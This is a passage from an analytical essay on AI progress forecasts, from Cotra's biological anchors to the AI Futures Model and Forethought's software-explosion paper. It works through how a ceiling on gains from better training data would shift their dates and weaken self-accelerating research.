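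| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Research effort, with diminishing returns | Proportional to algorithmic progress | None specific to data | Later date, by "a bit" |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI research effort, with diminishing returns | Inside software | 6 to 16 OOM for all software | Smaller and shorter acceleration |

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) projects progress by counting orders of magnitude of compute and software gains, as the worked example did. The delay rule therefore applies to it directly, and a bounded data term moves its dates later. Aschenbrenner also discusses the risk that developers run out of data, so a forecaster should check how much of that risk Aschenbrenner's range already covers before adding a ceiling.

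### Why Cotra's forecast came out too late

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, mostly because she expected software to improve by about 30% a year, while a later estimate put the rate at 200%. Her error is the best warning against setting cautious limits, because she had sensible reasons for caution.

Astral Codex Ten reproduces her reasoning. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and recorded how much compute this took. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the amount needed halved roughly every 16 months.

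Cotra then assumed slower progress than the study had found, for two reasons. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score, so large groups of researchers could work directly on improving it, which nobody could do for an AI system that didn't exist yet. Such a system might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. With growth of 30% a year, the requirement halves every 32 months, twice as long as in the study.

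Cotra's adjustment lowered the study's rate from 0.23 to 0.11 OOMs a year, which explains a little under a third of her shortfall from the later estimate of 0.48. The rest came from the study, which measured progress on a fairly easy task. Astral Codex Ten points to later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

A forecaster could give the same two reasons today for a low ceiling on data gains. Developers tune their data to popular tests, and a general system needs good data for many separate skills. Both arguments may be right, but in 2020 similar arguments moved a forecast in the wrong direction.

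The table below compares the effect of a slow rate with that of a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten describes the forecast as crossing about 12 OOM and says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. The table shows how long 12 OOM takes at 3.6x a year, then with only the software rate corrected, then with Crox's figures for both compute and software. Better data supplies 65% of software progress in each row.

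| Growth assumptions | Steady data (years) | 10x ceiling on data (years) | Delay from the ceiling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 21.6 | 23.2 | 1.6 |
| Software corrected | 13.1 | 18.1 | 5.0 |
| Compute and software corrected | 11.6 | 15.2 | 3.6 |

Correcting only the software rate brings the date forward by 8.5 years, compared with 10 years for correcting everything. These figures assume constant growth, so they don't reproduce Cotra's published median. The ceiling matters little in the first row because data gains are so slow that developers need more than 13 years to reach 10x. A forecaster who adds a ceiling to an old forecast without updating its software rate will wrongly conclude that the ceiling is unimportant.

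A forecaster in 2020 could also have set the right rate but too low a limit. If software improves 3x a year, developers pass a limit of 10x on all software gains in about two years, 100x in a little over four and 1,000x in a little over six. A 10x limit on data gains alone would have lasted longer, but it would already have failed, even without counting expert data or practice environments. Patel and Han measured a 12x gain between 2019 and 2025 just from choosing better web text.

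Limiting data alone is still a much milder assumption than Cotra's. In the baseline forecast, software improves 1.47x a year (0.167 OOM) even without data gains, faster than the 1.3x she assumes for all software. It is risky to use arguments about filtering web text to justify a limit on software progress as a whole.

### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson's model and GATE calculate software progress instead of assuming a rate. According to the AI Futures Project, both divide AI research and development into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute AI systems need to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. Automated tasks add to the research effort, which the models convert into software efficiency using a law in which gains get harder to find. The resulting effective compute determines how many tasks AI can automate next.

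A bounded data term therefore has two effects in these models. It reduces effective compute directly, and it also slows automation, which slows progress in algorithms. A simplified version of the loop shows the size of the second effect. Take the baseline forecast with its 6 OOM gap, and let each OOM gained raise the pace of all software work by a quarter of its starting value:

| Version | Steady data (years) | 10x ceiling (years) | Delay (years) |
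|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback from AI to research | 5.8 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| Feedback | 4.4 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

The feedback brings both dates forward but makes the delay longer, because the lost data gains would have sped up the research. The delay rises from 22% to 34% of the original waiting time.

Neither forecast has a published estimate of how a data ceiling would change its date, so only the direction is clear. The dates have already moved a lot for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten gives Davidson's original median as 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives 2040. When Crox replaced the inputs with Epoch AI's figures, the model gave 2030. GATE's median settings give 2034. The Epoch inputs include a software rate about four times as fast in OOMs, so a data ceiling would affect the updated Davidson model far more than the original.

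### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The model behind *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's time horizons and let AI systems speed up research along the way. It had no separate term for data. It also left out diminishing returns, so doubling research speed would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. The AI Futures Project later noticed this implicit assumption and removed it.

In December 2025 the project compared the old model with its replacement, using median settings. The date of the superhuman coder, an AI that far outperforms a leading company's whole coding staff, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years as follows:

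- About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, which includes the correction for diminishing returns.
- About one year came from slower growth in compute and staff.
- About one year came from counting the compute that experiments need.
- About one year came from updated estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow.

None of the five years came from data. A bounded data term would push the date later, as the correction for diminishing returns did, but it would be an additional change.

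#### What "proportional" data means

In the December post, Lifland writes that the new model implicitly assumes any progress in data is proportional to algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, data gains slow when new algorithms get harder to find, speed up when AI systems speed up algorithm research, and never run out on their own. Lifland adds that data could in practice be more or less of a bottleneck. If practice environments keep improving faster than algorithms, a separate data term would make the forecast date earlier.

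Lifland's own median for full automation of coding was mid-2032, 18 months later than the late 2030 date the model gave with his settings. Data bottlenecks explain only part of this gap, for which he gives two main reasons. First, he expects the model to contain unknown errors, and he had found that allowing for such errors helped before. The earlier model put the superhuman coder in December 2028, he put it in 2030 on instinct, and by the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Second, he expects data bottlenecks to cause a modest delay, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic text. He doesn't say how much of the gap comes from each reason.

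The worked example gives a rough idea of how much of Lifland's adjustment comes from data. Late 2030 was about 4.9 years away, a gap of 5.1 OOM at baseline growth. A 10x ceiling on the whole data term would delay the date by about 11 months. If nearly half of the data term recurs, as in the earlier split, the delay is between three and four months. These figures are not Lifland's and leave out feedback from AI to research, but they suggest that data accounts for a minority of his adjustment unless the ceiling is very low.

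Adding a ceiling to this model also requires care with calibration, because better data has contributed to the trend from which the project extrapolates its compute requirement. Suppose the trend reaches the milestone in five years. With data included, effective compute grows 1.033 OOM a year, so the gap is 5.2 OOM. If data gains stop immediately, the milestone arrives after 7.1 years. But a forecaster who also removes data from the calibration gets a gap of only 3.6 OOM, which the remaining growth closes in the same five years, so the ceiling appears to make no difference.

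The AI Futures Project corrected a similar mismatch in August 2026. Its model had assumed that current progress matched what humans would achieve without AI help. AI systems had already begun to speed up research noticeably, so the model understated the growth in effective compute behind recent trends. The project says this made its forecast dates too early.

#### The updates of 2026

The milestone in these updates is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

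| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, new models |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Two new ways to set the compute requirement |

The April update moved both medians because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress, so that time horizons double every 4 months in Kokotajlo's view and every 4.5 in Lifland's, instead of 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks the milestone requires from three years to one. None of the listed reasons concerns training data. (The April update also describes Lifland's earlier median as early 2032, not mid-2032.)

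In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives to time horizons for setting the compute requirement. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other extrapolates revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is encouraging but provides little evidence about data, since all three extend trends from a period when data was improving quickly. If data gains ran out, all three would give dates that are too early. The update repeated Lifland's paragraph on data bottlenecks, so the treatment of data had not changed since December.

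The project's forecasts then moved sharply. On 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3x to 3x would not have surprised them, and guessed that AI systems caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

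All of the update's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. A company would prefer such an AI to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

A bounded data term barely affects a forecast for a milestone only a year away. If compute still grows 3.6x a year and a 1.7x speed-up of total growth comes entirely from software, software improves by 1.20 OOM a year, about 2.5 times the baseline, and the data term rises from 0.31 to 0.78 OOM a year. With a 10x ceiling on data gains, a milestone one year away at that pace would arrive about two months later. However, developers would use up half of the available data gain in about 11 months, instead of 2.2 years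 at the baseline rate.

The speed-up itself is the larger uncertainty. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that Cotra, who now works at METR, called for far more and better concrete evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's estimate also relies on scores from tests made up of well-specified tasks. Developers can build practice environments most easily for such tasks, so some of the faster progress may come from better-targeted data and transfer poorly to other work.

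In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues for slower progress. He cites internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, which he says show much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's real-world task lengths grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. If he is right, the milestone gap is larger than the AI Futures Project assumes, and a ceiling on gains from better data has more time to affect the forecast.

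Cotra made a similar point about narrow benchmarks in 2020, and it led her to estimate far too low a rate of software progress. Naam's argument is stronger because he has measurements from real work, while Cotra had to guess. Even so, slow growth over four months at one company is weak evidence about a limit.

The record of *AI 2027* gives some support to both sides. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. According to the November estimate, the effect of AI on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters should be wary of a ceiling chosen to match either reading.

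### What a ceiling does to self-accelerating research

Many of these forecasts include a feedback loop in which better AI does more AI research, which produces better software and so even better AI. If the loop is strong enough, software keeps improving faster and faster without any additional chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. A bounded data term could weaken this loop far more than it would delay a forecast without one.

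Forethought's paper forecasts software progress from the point when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times faster. Its median guess is that progress then becomes 8 times faster than in 2020 to 2024, with training compute and experiment compute held constant. The paper counts both data and algorithms as software but doesn't separate them, and Forethought acknowledges that its model can't distinguish an AI that writes better synthetic text from one that designs better algorithms.

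#### Forethought's limit of 6 to 16 OOM

The paper's ceiling applies to all software, and Forethought estimates it in two steps. It first assumes that training the automated researchers takes about 10^28 FLOP, while a person learns over a lifetime with the equivalent of about 10^24. Matching human learning would therefore save about 4 OOM, which Forethought widens to between 2 and 6. It then lists ways to learn more efficiently than people do:

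| Source of gain over human learning | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More data than a person can take in | 10x | 100,000x |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3x | 10x |
| Better-quality data | 3x | 300x |
| Four improvements to learning algorithms and coordination | 81x | 300,000x |

The last row multiplies four separate estimates. Together the rows give about 4 to 14 OOM, and Forethought lowers the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the first step gives 6 to 16 OOM.

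The first row covers data quantity. A human brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than the usual rule for language models recommends. AI developers already give their models much more data for their size than a brain gets, and a forecast counts the compute for extra tokens separately. A data term measures relevance and quality, which multiply to between 9x and 3,000x, or about a quarter of the OOMs at both the low and high ends.

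This range, 1 to 3.5 OOM, is the closest any of these forecasts comes to a ceiling on data quality. Only its upper end falls outside the earlier ceilings of 2x to 1,000x. But it measures the gain over what a human expert learns from, and includes material better than any that people now produce. It also counts from the date when AI takes over the research. Developers will have used some of the gains by then, so the paper's model tends to overestimate how much is left. Forethought says this step involves "a fair amount of guesswork", and its total is well beyond the largest software gain it cites, 2 OOM over three years.

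#### When the loop stops accelerating

Progress accelerates as long as the returns to research are above 1. Forethought's median starting value is 1.2, and the returns fall steadily to zero at the ceiling, so they reach 1 after a sixth of the distance to it. With the median ceiling of 11 OOM, progress speeds up for about 1.8 OOM and slows down after that.

Separating data from algorithms changes this result. Suppose software is the product of the two, with separate returns that add up to 1.2. If data supplies 65% of software progress, its returns are 0.78 and the returns to algorithms are 0.42. Once data gains run out, the acceleration ends because only the 0.42 remains, which is below the required 1. With a total of 1.2, this happens whenever data supplies more than a sixth of the progress.

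Greenblatt's argument that companies would move researchers from data back to algorithms helps less here than in an ordinary forecast. The move would raise effort on algorithms by a fixed factor, which gives a one-time gain but doesn't change how many doublings of software each further doubling of effort produces.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho raises a related problem with the estimated returns. Earlier estimates used a software rate of 3x a year, but Ho's best guess is now 10x, which is 2.1 times as fast in OOMs. Assuming the same growth in research effort, the estimated returns roughly double, and an explosion looks more likely. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because the 3x covers only pre-training while the 10x also includes post-training. Ho also thinks much of the measured progress came from better data. If so, returns would fall again when the data gains ran out.

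#### Whether data escapes the compute limit

Ho also gives a reason to expect a weaker loop. Scale-dependent algorithms produce much of their gain only as training compute grows, so these gains stop if AI systems do the research while training compute stays fixed. According to Epoch AI, Ho knows of no existing model of the explosion that counts growth in training compute as a source of software progress.

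Better data may avoid this limit. An AI system could build a better practice environment and benefit from it without a larger training run, and Ho suggests that better environments alone might be enough for an explosion. He notes that data gains could also depend on scale. For example, strict filters work best in small runs.

A data ceiling matters most in this case. The table shows one year of software progress, in OOMs, with research 8 times faster and compute fixed. In the last two rows, 88% of the gains from algorithms disappear because they depend on scale. The 88% is the share of Gundlach and colleagues' revised total that came from transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing.

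| Assumptions | Algorithms | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady data, no scale dependence | 1.34 | 2.48 | 3.8 |
| 10x ceiling on data, no scale dependence | 1.34 | 0.92 | 2.3 |
| Steady data, scale-dependent algorithms | 0.16 | 2.48 | 2.6 |
| 10x ceiling on data, scale-dependent algorithms | 0.16 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

The first row equals almost four years of ordinary progress from compute and software combined, in one year. The last row equals about one year of ordinary progress, so the 8x speed-up only makes up for the lack of growth in compute. Either assumption alone leaves a large acceleration, but together they remove nearly all of it. At the normal pace of research, the same 10x ceiling reduces the first year's software progress by only about 9%, compared with 41% with the speed-up.

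The 8x is a generous assumption for data, even if Greenblatt is right that data work is especially easy to automate, because better data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. The AI Futures Project added the time this training takes to its forecasting model in August, and very fast accelerations became less likely.

Ho leans towards thinking that compute bottlenecks will be strong, and gives about a 15% chance to 5 OOM of software progress in a single year. In the table, even steady data gains combined with no scale dependence fall short of that. Getting there would require AI to speed up research by more than 8x, or the data term to have a much higher starting rate and a correspondingly higher ceiling. A forecaster who considers 5 OOM in a year plausible should state how much of that progress would come from data, and what the AI systems would be making that data from.
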